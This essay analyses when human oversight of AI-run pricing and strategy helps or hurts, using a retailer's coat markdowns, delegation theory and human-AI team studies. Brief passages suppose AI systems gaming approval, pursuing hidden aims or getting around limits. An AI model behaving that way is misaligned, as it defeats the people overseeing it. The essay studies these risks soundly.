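# Does human oversight of AI-run production and strategy improve or worsen outcomes?

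## What does it mean for people to oversee AI that runs production or sets strategy?

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement in which a person can approve, change, stop or later correct what an AI system does. Companies use AI systems to set prices, allocate staff, write software and draft business strategy, usually with somebody in a position to intervene. That person can catch the system's mistakes, but can also overturn a good decision, delay an urgent one, or approve a bad one without reading it. Whether oversight makes results better or worse therefore depends on the setting, and a fair part of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "oversight" or "better".

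*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop", which is older than today's AI, to three separate fields. In aviation, the human has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises the consequential act, and in machine learning the human gives feedback from which the system learns. A manager who reviews an AI's output may be doing all three at once, and often no one has said which of them matters.

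### One retailer's prices

Suppose a clothing chain has too many winter coats. Software uses past sales, stock levels, competitors' prices and the weather to predict how many will sell at each price, and calculates a markdown of 30%. The manager responsible for coats would have chosen 40%.

Cases like this are now common. Gap uses a tool of this kind to inform its markdowns, according to *AI tools help brands curb Black Friday deals, from clothes to skincare*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The pricing firm Kapnova told Reuters that its software had advised a beauty brand to offer 30% off a product on Black Friday instead of the 40% the brand had planned. One vendor argues that managers are too quick to cut prices when stock isn't selling, which may be right, though the vendor sells the alternative. The manager may also have private information, meaning something relevant that never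 reached the software, such as a faulty zip on half the coats. The online retailer Zalando has run pricing experiments that bear on whether the manager or the software tends to be right.

The manager's options for dealing with the 30% depend on how the chain has set up its pricing system. If the old price stays until the manager approves the new one, the manager is *in the loop*. McDonald's describes its own pricing tool in roughly this way. In a statement reproduced in Modern Retail's *Pricing tactics come under scrutiny in the age of AI*, the company said that the tool only makes recommendations and that franchisees decide what to charge. If new prices take effect automatically while the manager watches and steps in on exceptions, the manager is *on the loop*. Digital shelf labels make that easier to run, and Associated Press' *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted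 Pricing Tools* (2026) describes them as fast replacing paper tags in grocery aisles. If the manager only sets a margin target and a price floor, then reviews the results each month, the manager is *over the loop*.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approving decisions differs from vetoing them in kind rather than degree. No decision can be made without the approver, while someone with a veto can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If a manager who must approve price changes goes on holiday, prices freeze, but if the manager only has a veto, prices keep changing and nobody checks them. An inattentive approver can be worse than an absent one, because a compulsory sign-off still counts as approval however routine it has become. Someone who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day may not be judging any of the decisions, even though each one requires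 that click.

An *override* is a person's replacement of the AI's decision with another. The approver who rejects 30% and enters 40% has overridden the software, and so has the monitor who changes a live price. A later audit comes after customers have paid, so it can change only the next batch of prices, through new settings or retraining. Oversight is live if the person can act before the decision takes effect, so if the software computes prices overnight and someone reviews them before the shops open, Baum and Laux would still count that as live oversight with a lag. Goal-setting comes before all of these and shapes which prices the software can choose.

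Baum and Laux class audits and limits set in advance as "on the loop" oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for setting goals and reviewing overall results. This separate term is more useful for thinking about firms, because it covers roughly what senior managers do with human staff. The paper also identifies a typical failure of each kind of oversight. Approving each decision gives the tightest control but is the slowest, and at high volume it becomes rubber-stamping. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. People "over the loop" can oversee any volume of decisions but learn late about harm to individuals.

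One person can hold several of these positions at once. The coat manager might have to approve any cut above 50%, monitor smaller cuts, and set the floor that no cut can go below.

Having a person approve each step becomes impractical when AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, work for hours or days. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and scientific-computing work by Anthropic's Claude Code that lasted days. The paper's design keeps some checkpoints, where the agent pauses until a person gives permission, and otherwise relies on limits that people write in advance and separate software enforces.

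### What AI now runs

Survey estimates of how much AI does without a person depend heavily on how the pollster words the question. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that already use AI agents, 41% said they let those agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports another survey, of 3,600 business decision-makers, in which more than half said their teams' AI can act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that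 would have required a person's approval a year earlier.

Other surveys from the same autumn found much more caution. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports Tata Consultancy Services research in which only 10% of organisations let AI agents decide alone across several business functions. In Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026), 77% of companies hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. These findings are compatible, since a firm can let an AI agent pay invoices under some limit and refuse it everything else. All of them are managers' accounts of their own organisations, and some come from consultancies with services to sell.

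Usage records provide firmer but narrower evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by AI agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Among Claude Code users, newcomers switched off step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), rather than lost interest. The data end in early 2026, and AI agents have become considerably more capable since. Deployed systems may also have little autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)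 cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Better than what, and on which measure?

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a thought experiment about two hospitals that use the same AI, "DocBot", to plan treatment. One hospital follows DocBot's plans automatically, while doctors at the other review each plan and may change it. Suppose DocBot is right 90% of the time and doctors on their own are right 80% of the time.

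Suppose the reviewed plans turn out right 85% of the time. That is five points better than doctors working alone and five points worse than DocBot alone, so whether oversight helped depends on the comparison. If the doctors alone were instead right 95% of the time and the pair 92%, adding doctors would improve on DocBot, but the hospital would do better with the doctors alone. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. This requires beating the better of the two, which is much harder than beating the weaker one. According to In-Mind's reading of the research, people working with AI rarely beat the AI alone, though they may do slightly better than people alone.

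The right comparison depends on the choice a firm faces. A retailer that already prices automatically and is considering adding a manager should compare a manager working with the AI against the AI alone. A retailer whose managers still price by hand should compare the combination against the managers alone. A firm that can choose any arrangement should compare the combination against whichever does better alone, the AI or the managers. Studies that compare it only against unaided people are of little use to such a firm.

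Average results are the easiest outcome to measure, but they can hide tail losses, which are rare and very large. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the example of software that reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. The accuracy score hardly changes because nearly every character is right, but the payment is ten times too large. Lonkar would bar a system with a better overall score from running unattended if it might exceed a fixed limit on such critical errors, and would let a system with a lower score go forward if it stayed within every limit. Oversight that slightly lowers average results can still be worthwhile if it prevents tail losses.

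Speed is a third measure, and it usually counts against review, because a weekend price is worthless if it isn't approved until Monday. Accountability is harder to measure. According to In-Mind, people affected by AI decisions are more comfortable when a human takes part, partly because they expect to be able to argue with someone. That comfort is misplaced if the person has no power to change the decision. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a lender whose reviewer sees about 300 AI proposals a day and approves account freezes that should have been rejected. They argue that the lender is still accountable for those freezes, and that the reviewer is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for harm they had no means to prevent. Legal duties of oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act, do not by themselves give reviewers the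 means to prevent such harm.

### What one review is worth

For a single decision, a short formula captures most of the trade-off:

**net value of review = p·q·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c**

Here p is the AI's error rate, q is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and L is the loss from an error. The second term is the damage a reviewer can do, where f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns and M is the loss each time. The last term, c, is the cost of the review.

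Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions. Any mistake costs 100, and each review costs 1. If the AI errs 10% of the time, review saves an average of 6 per decision by catching errors, loses 4.5 by overturning correct decisions and costs 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 9%, and at an error rate of 2% it produces a net loss of 4.7 per decision.

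In the last case, the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the reviewer fixes 12 of them. The reviewer also wrongly changes 49 of the 980 correct decisions, so the firm ends up with 57 wrong decisions instead of the 20 it would have had with the AI alone. The reviewer is as good as before, but the AI has improved, leaving fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. A review that paid for itself last year can therefore lose money this year with the same people doing it.

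If an uncaught AI error instead costs 1,000 and everything else stays the same, review gains 6.1 per decision at a 2% error rate, and the break-even error rate falls to about 1%. Review still raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 57, but it is worthwhile because the 12 AI errors the reviewer fixes would have cost more than the errors the reviewer adds.

Most of the damage in the losing case comes from f, the rate at which the reviewer spoils correct decisions. At a 2% error rate and a loss of 100, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer spoils no more than about one correct decision in 500. There is some reason to doubt that people manage this. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS. Their most common reason for overriding an AI was that it had not explained its answer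 well enough, which they gave more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. A badly explained answer may also be wrong, so the survey suggests that f may be high but does not measure it.

Others have derived similar formulas. Lonkar combines the errors a reviewer misses and the errors a reviewer introduces into a single leftover error rate, and finds that review is worthwhile only when the probability that the output is already correct is less than one minus the sum of that rate and the cost of review as a fraction of the loss. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases, regardless of which is more accurate overall.

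Yu and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. For illustration, they set the loss from each review at 1 unit, from a missed warm day at 100, and from a false alarm at 3. With a perfect reviewer, it is then worth checking a prediction of "safe" once the risk of error passes 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only once it passes 33%. The share of days reviewed made a large difference. One rule that sent 75% of days to review led to a loss of 1.24 units a day, about twice the 0.60 under a fully automatic policy that took the unequal losses into account. A simple rule that sent only the least certain 31% led to a loss of 0.42.

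The loss from an error can also far exceed the time saved by not checking. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), trusting AI drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, where otherwise none did. At 600 minutes of trouble per wrong figure, the average loss was 135 minutes per brief. Skipping the check would have made sense only if a wrong figure caused less than about 95 minutes of trouble. The experiment was small and its prompt fixed the 600 minutes, so it is better evidence for the method than for the size of the effect.

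To use any of this, a firm needs to know p, and for a good AI system that means checking many decisions. If n independent decisions contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore needs about 33 error-free decisions to rule out the 9% break-even point in the first example, and about 300 to rule out the 1% point, where errors cost 1,000. It needs more if the decisions resemble one another, as prices for forty shades of the same coat do.

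The formula accounts for delay only through c, although one slow reviewer holds up every decision in the queue. It also leaves out learning. Corrections can improve the AI, which makes today's review more valuable than the formula implies, while a manager who no longer sets prices may lose the skill that made q high. Because the formula includes only expected losses, it gives one loss of 1,000 the same weight as ten losses of 100, even if the single loss would close the firm.

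The formula also treats p, q and f as fixed, when each may respond to the others. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them, so q may fall as the AI improves. An AI system trained to win approval may come to produce work that gets approved, whether or not it is right. The formula also assumes that the AI has the job with or without review. EY found that 54% of organisations able to monitor, detect and recover from errors across most of their AI agents trust those agents with financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. This is only a correlation, and confident firms may both monitor and delegate more. But if owners are willing to hand over a decision only because they can step in later, part of the value of oversight is the delegation it permits, which can't be measured by adding up the results of individual reviews.

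## When should an owner or manager hand a decision to AI?

Delegation means that a principal gives an agent the right to decide, fully or within limits. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly between chief executives and their division managers or between legislatures and their committees. The agent usually knows more about the case than the principal does, but wants something slightly different. By delegating, the principal benefits from the agent's knowledge but loses some control over how the agent uses it. A clothing chain considering whether to let software set its markdowns is in much the same position.

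### Setting limits in advance

In 1977, and again in 1984 in *On The Theory of Delegation*, Bengt Holmström considered a principal who can't observe the facts on which the right decision depends, and can't reward or fine the agent for what it chooses. The principal can only fix a set of permitted decisions and let the agent pick one. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, set out the assumptions behind his standard example. The agent knows the right decision exactly but always aims above it by a fixed amount, b, called its bias. The principal knows only b and that the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and its own ideal.

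In the coat example, let 0 stand for no markdown and 1 for a markdown of 50%. The software can calculate the right markdown for every coat, but its vendor built it to clear stock, so its target is always 10 percentage points too high. On the 0-to-1 scale, that makes b equal to 0.2.

A manager who knows nothing about a particular coat does best to choose 25% every time. The average loss is then the variance of a uniform variable, 1/12, or 0.083. If the software can choose freely, it is off by exactly b every time, so the loss is b², or 0.040.

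Now suppose the software may choose anything up to 1 − b, which is a markdown of 40%. Where the right markdown is below 30%, nothing changes, and the software still goes 10 points too deep. Above 30% it would like to go past 40% but has to stop there. It is 10 points too deep when the right answer is 30%, exactly right at 40%, and 10 points too shallow at 50%. Averaging over both ranges gives

**(1 − 2b)·b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3**

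which is 0.029 at b = 0.2. The limit beats both extremes, and it never makes a single markdown worse than the software's free choice would have been.

The cap should be 1 − b because that is the owner's best choice given what the owner knows when the software reaches the cap. At that point the owner knows only that the right markdown is between 30% and 50%, so the best choice is the midpoint, 40%. Ball and Gao (2023) give this reasoning for a wider class of cases in *Benefiting from Bias*. They credit Holmström with proving that, under these assumptions, the owner can do no better than to set a simple range of permitted decisions.

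The result changes if the right decision can take only a few values. Anesi and Seidmann keep the other assumptions and find that the best set of permitted decisions then has gaps in it. These gaps can stop a small bias from affecting the decision at all. Suppose the only markdowns that are ever right are 0, 25% and 50%, and the chain permits just those three. Software that aims 10 points too deep will still pick the right one every time, because it is the permitted markdown nearest to the software's target.

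Some of Holmström's assumptions fit software better than they fit people. Firms don't pay pricing software bonuses, and they can write a cap into its code. But the owner also has to leave the agent's choices beneath the cap alone, which is harder. If the software picks 25%, an owner who knows b can work out that the right markdown is 15%, and will want to change it. A human agent who expects to be corrected will reveal less of what they know. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a principal who deals with a long series of agents, and find that a cap is still best when the bias is small.

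### Asking for advice, or keeping a veto

An owner who always corrects the agent's choice is only taking advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that an owner does better to hand a decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for its advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the owner's uncertainty.

The coat example shows why. Suppose the software exaggerates to get deeper markdowns, and the manager adjusts its figures downward. The software then exaggerates further to compensate, and the manager can no longer learn anything from precise figures. Only vague advice remains credible, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. At b = 0.2, the software can credibly convey only whether the right markdown is below or above 5%, and the manager then chooses 2.5% or 27.5%. For a coat that should get exactly 5%, the software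 aims for 15%, which is 12.5 points from either choice, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The average loss is 0.061.

| Average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Manager decides after advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Software decides freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Software decides up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.075 |

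At b = 0.4 the manager gets no useful advice from the software, and giving the software full discretion is the worst option. Capped delegation is still slightly better than the manager's guess, and remains better until b reaches 0.5. Adding layers to the organisation can also reverse the ranking of delegation over advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior one with the opposite bias, and finds that delegation does worse than advice over some range of misalignment.

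I am wary of applying Dessein's result directly to AI, because the result assumes an adviser who slants their answers in anticipation of how the principal will use them.

Ordinary forecasting software doesn't adjust its advice to sway the manager. If it always reports the right markdown plus 10 points, the manager can subtract 10 points and lose nothing, a better result than any row of the table. A system whose training rewards any figure managers accept, right or not, is closer to Dessein's adviser.

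Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. An agent who expects vetoes proposes what the principal will accept, so some of the agent's information is lost. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, replied that this finding fails in another reasonable model, so there is no general theoretical answer on whether vetoes help. A veto's effect also depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. Mylovanov (2004) proved that a veto can achieve anything that other rules of this type can, provided the principal can choose the default decision and otherwise has almost no control. If refusing the software's markdown means that coats stay at full price all winter, the manager will accept some poor proposals. Refusal is a more useful threat when the default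 is a sensible standard markdown.

### When neither side knows the answer

So far the software has known the right markdown exactly. Suppose instead that both sides estimate it, with errors that average out to zero. The software's total error is then its bias plus its random error, and the average square of that sum is b² plus the variance of the random error. The manager has no bias and loses only the variance of the manager's own error. Delegation therefore wins when

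**b² + AI's error variance < human's error variance**

If the manager is typically off by 12.5 points, the manager's loss is 0.25², or 0.0625. Software with a typical random error of 5 points and a bias of 10 points has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so the chain should hand over the decision. If the manager's typical error were 9 points, the manager's loss would fall to about 0.032. Even eliminating the software's random error would not then justify letting it decide without limits, because the bias alone produces a loss of 0.04. The chain would have to reduce the bias or limit its effect.

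The variances in the inequality reflect private information. Software without data on the faulty zips will make large errors on those coats and small ones on the rest, so a firm should make the comparison separately for each kind of decision. The inequality compares the AI alone with the person alone, so it doesn't show whether the two could do better by pooling what they know.

### Who really decides

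A firm can keep the formal right to make a decision and still lose control of it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its model, a principal and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which of several projects is worth doing, and each learns either everything or nothing. If the principal learns everything, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes because her own pick might be much worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

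Rubber-stamping is thus a sensible response to having too little time, but only if the proposals are on average better than doing nothing, as Aghion and Tirole's model assumes. They list overload and urgency among the causes of rubber-stamping. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies their distinction between formal and real authority to AI, arguing that a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off.

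The model also gives a way to price the right to overrule. Let V be the profit from the principal's favourite project, and k the share of V that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. She learns the answer with probability m, and the subordinate with probability a. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, her expected profit is

**if she keeps authority: m·V + (1 − m)·a·k·V**

**if she hands it over: a·k·V + (1 − a)·m·V**

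If m and a stay fixed, the principal does better by keeping authority than by delegating. The difference is m·a·(1 − k)·V, which is never negative. If V is 100, k is 0.8, and each side has an even chance of learning the answer, she gets 70 by keeping authority and 65 by delegating. Delegation can be better for her only because it changes how much each side investigates. A subordinate whom no one can overrule has more reason to investigate, and the principal has less. If a rises to 0.9 and m falls to 0.2 as a result, delegating gives her 74, more than the 70 she got by keeping authority, and saves her time.

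This reason for delegating applies poorly to AI, because pricing software, for example, keeps working the same way after a manager overrules it. Aghion and Tirole's other reason, that people will accept lower pay for control over what matters to them, doesn't apply either. The remaining reason is to save the principal's time, which they point out is scarce and rarely has a price. But they also assume that an informed principal is never wrong. Real managers overrule some correct decisions, so giving up the right to overrule can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change how the AI performs.

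Their advice on which decisions to keep carries over more easily. If the principal would know the right answer anyway with a probability above k, she might as well keep the decision, and they expect firms to do this in the areas the firms know best. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, "contingent delegation", which amounts to oversight on the loop with a cost for each reversal. If a reversal costs 30, she will let a mistake that loses 10 stand but reverse one that loses 100. This keeps some protection against large losses, provided she learns of the mistake while she can still reverse it.

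### Keeping people interested

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled in 2020 how delegating decisions to AI affects staff effort. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises their result: a firm that wants effort from its staff may refuse to delegate to an AI that performs better, because delegating weakens people's incentive to invest in their own judgement.

Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 decisions right and has no useful answer for the other 20. A manager who investigates finds the right answer in 70% of cases, whether or not the AI has one. If the AI has authority, the manager's work matters only in the 20 cases the AI can't handle, so the manager may decide that investigating isn't worth the effort. The firm then gets 80 decisions right. If the manager has authority, investigates every case and follows the AI when the investigation finds nothing, the firm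 gets 70 + 24 = 94 right. Even if the manager gets six of those wrong by pursuing private aims, the firm still gets 88 right. In this case the firm should leave the manager in charge, even though the AI is the better predictor.

By the same arithmetic, a firm does better to hand the decision to the AI once it is accurate enough. If the AI gets 97 right alone, a manager in charge who still spoils six brings the total down to about 93. The argument also assumes that authority is the only way to motivate the manager, but a firm might pay the manager directly for careful investigation. There is little evidence on any of this. Espinal Maya's review of 120 papers on AI and work design found only 14 with direct evidence on who should hold decision authority.

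Limits can also motivate people to learn the facts. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent initially knows no more than the principal and must make an effort to learn more. When the agent's bias is small, the best set of permitted decisions has a cap and a gap around the choice the agent would make without investigating. A manager who may not fall back on the usual 25% has more reason to find out whether a coat needs 10% or 40%. Under some conditions on the effort required, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because the gap then punishes ignorance with less harm to the principal.

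### One kind of decision, or all of them

A firm rarely knows how biased its AI is, and it may want to hand over a whole class of decisions before seeing any of them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) start from that uncertainty and judge an AI on three properties. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth, alignment is how closely its aims match the firm's, and reach is the range of actions and problems open to it, which may be wider than the firm's.

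Their simplest example has two possible states of the world, which could be a cold winter and a mild one. Holding the price of coats gains 1 in a cold winter and loses 1 in a mild one, and the payoffs from clearing them are reversed. The principal thinks the two winters equally likely, so either choice has an expected payoff of zero. The AI will assign a probability of 80% to cold if the winter is cold, and 90% to mild if it is mild. In a cold winter, its probabilities give holding an expected payoff of 0.6, so it holds. In a mild winter, they give clearing an expected payoff of 0.8, so it clears. Delegation is worth 1 because the AI makes the right choice in both cases.

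The AI shares the principal's aims in that example. A misaligned AI could make the same choices there and still cause a loss in a different decision. Suppose the AI also attaches an extra value of 1 to clearing stock, whatever the weather. Its choices in the example stay the same, because in a cold winter it still rates holding at 0.6 and clearing at only 0.4. But if clearing loses 0.5 in any weather and holding loses nothing, the AI will clear, because the extra value it attaches to clearing outweighs the loss.

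That is roughly why delegating every decision is so demanding. Drawing on earlier work by Kevin Dorst and others, Herrmann and colleagues report that a principal who shares the AI's aims should be willing to delegate every decision only if she has "total trust" in it. This means that if she learns the AI expects an option to be worth at least a given amount, she must expect at least that amount too, whatever the option or amount. Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to cases where aims may differ. They prove that once the principal learns what the AI believes and values, she must also rank actions as it does. Across a wide enough range of decisions, almost any difference in aims will produce a choice she would reject.

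Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The principal compares her average result over the problems she would face with the AI's average result over the problems it would face, and she can accept some bad choices if the overall result is better. Access to more options can be enough to justify delegating. In another of their examples, Alice can open three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob can open those and two more. They have the same beliefs and aims, and they open the same boxes when they can. Over the boxes each might face, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.9, so she should delegate even if he charges a fee of 1.

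Wider reach can also make outcomes worse. Software that reprices every coat in every shop each hour has options that no manager has, but it can repeat one mistake in every shop before anyone notices.

### Where the theory fits AI badly

Herrmann and colleagues identify the assumption of a known bias as unrealistic for AI. Suppose the software's bias is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. The average is still 0.2, but the expected loss from letting the software decide without limits is 0.08, twice the earlier figure and hardly better than the manager's guess. The best single cap falls from 0.8 to about 0.72 and cuts the loss to 0.044. Uncertainty about what an AI is pursuing is therefore a reason to tighten its limits, but not necessarily to take the decision back. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (2018) shows that a simple cap remains the best form of limit for any distribution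 of possible biases, if the person delegating is sufficiently risk-averse.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that, for small, repeated decisions, a firm can try to learn the bias by delegating and watching the results. They note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A chain can find out within a season whether its software cuts coat prices too far, but it can't use the same method to learn whether an AI should choose its next acquisition.

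The theory also assumes that the principal sets the agent's limits, but when a firm buys in AI, the vendor has already set some of them. Park calls this "stacked delegation". In an experiment with 20 business decisions, each with two options, Park compared versions of an open model from before and after its developer trained it to follow certain values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A firm can still enforce its own price cap outside the model, but it can't make the model propose every price the cap allows.

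It is also doubtful that the AI's bias stays constant. Herrmann and colleagues assume an AI with consistent beliefs and aims, but acknowledge that real systems may have preferences that shift with context. The bias b that a firm measures on coats in October may not hold for shoes in March, or after someone rewords the prompt.

Finally, in all of these models the agent stays within the permitted set. That assumption is fair for software that only outputs a price, but less safe for an AI agent with tools, which may find a way around a limit. The off-switch game models how an agent's goal affects whether it would let a person stop it.

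## When do a person and an AI together decide better than the AI alone?

If the manager and the software each estimate the right markdown for a coat, the chain doesn't have to choose between them. It can combine the two figures. Suppose neither has a bias, the software is typically off by 5 percentage points and the manager by 10, and their errors are unrelated. Variance is the square of the typical error, so the manager's error variance is four times the software's. Call them 4 and 1. A combined estimate that gives the manager's figure a weight of w, and the software's figure the rest, has an error variance of

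**(1 − w)²·1 + w²·4**

The best weights are 20% for the manager and 80% for the software, which bring the variance down to 0.8, so even a manager whose typical error is twice the software's can improve the estimate. But if the chain weights the two equally, the variance is 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the manager. The typical error falls from 5 percentage points to about 4.5 with the best weights and rises to about 5.6 with equal ones. The manager improves the estimate at any weight below 40% and worsens it above that.

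The manager's and the software's errors are rarely unrelated, though, because both use much the same sales figures. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the combined estimate becomes 1 + 3w², so any weight on the manager makes the estimate worse, even though the manager is as accurate as before. Giving the weaker judge a positive weight helps only if the correlation is lower than the stronger judge's typical error divided by the weaker judge's, which here is 5/10. At a correlation of 0.25, the manager's best weight is 12.5%, and the variance falls only from 1 to 0.94.

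A person who is less accurate than the AI improves the decision only if they bring different information and whoever makes the final decision gives it about the right weight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some information and also receives an AI's advice. It defines a signal as any information that bears on the decision, and the signal's value as how much it would reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly. The marginal value of the AI's signal is how much further it could reduce that loss for a person who already has other information. If an AI picks up the same features of an X-ray as a specialist, its signal may have a high value by itself but a marginal value close to zero for that specialist.

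A judgment's marginal value, meaning what it adds to another judgment, can also exceed its value on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their mistakes are independent. A flag from one of them, without the other's result, raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, the probability is 83%.

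These definitions assume perfect use. For squared error and some related measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

**gain from the AI's advice = marginal value of its signal − penalty for misusing it**

The penalty measures how far, on average, the person's decisions fall short of the best decisions possible with both sources. Seeing the advice could never hurt someone who combined the sources perfectly, but a person who misuses it badly enough would do better without it.

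The misuse they examine is correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they rest partly on the same facts. A manager sees weak early sales and leans towards a deep markdown. The software, working from the same sales data, recommends one too. The manager takes this as confirmation and cuts the price further, although the evidence is no stronger.

In their model, information consists of many equally useful clues, and a more capable AI has more of them. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate the AI is but ignores the overlap. The table shows how much information the AI must have, as a multiple of the person's, for each arrangement to be best. It applies their formulas to a case where the person's own clues are worth as much as what everyone knew beforehand.

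| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With an overlap below one half, even a weak AI adds more new clues than repeated ones, so its advice always helps the person. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the few new clues. A stronger AI improves them, and an even stronger one does better alone. With high overlap, the combination is never best, and the firm should switch directly from the person to the AI once the AI has more information than the person.

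Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between what a person and an AI know stays roughly constant as the AI improves, because an AI that draws more clues from the same pool picks up clues the person already has and clues the person lacks in steady proportions. They conclude that if people don't get better at using AI, the AI alone will eventually decide better than the two together, whatever the overlap.

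That conclusion is too strong. Their own equations imply that the AI alone can beat the assisted person only if it has more than half of the *person's* clues. Suppose the manager has 10 clues, the software has 50, and what everyone knew beforehand is worth another 10 clues. On a scale where deciding with no clues loses 1, the manager alone loses 0.500 and the software alone loses 0.167. If they share 4 clues, a manager who takes the software's advice and double-counts those 4 loses 0.159, slightly less than the software alone. If they share 8, the assisted manager loses 0.176, so the chain should leave the decision to the software.

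So if the software can't get six of the manager's ten clues, it never overtakes the assisted manager, however many other clues it gathers. The outcome depends on whether firms feed what their staff know into their systems, which many are trying to do. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap changes when an AI gains access to new kinds of data. The manager's remaining advantage may also be too small to justify a salary, which the model doesn't count. In the example with 4 shared clues, the manager's input cuts the loss by less than 5% compared with the software alone.

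### What the experiments show on average

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes, or differences in average performance, from 106 such experiments. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a manager does when approving a price.

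The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI raised people's performance by 0.46 when they were better than the AI on their own, but adding people lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

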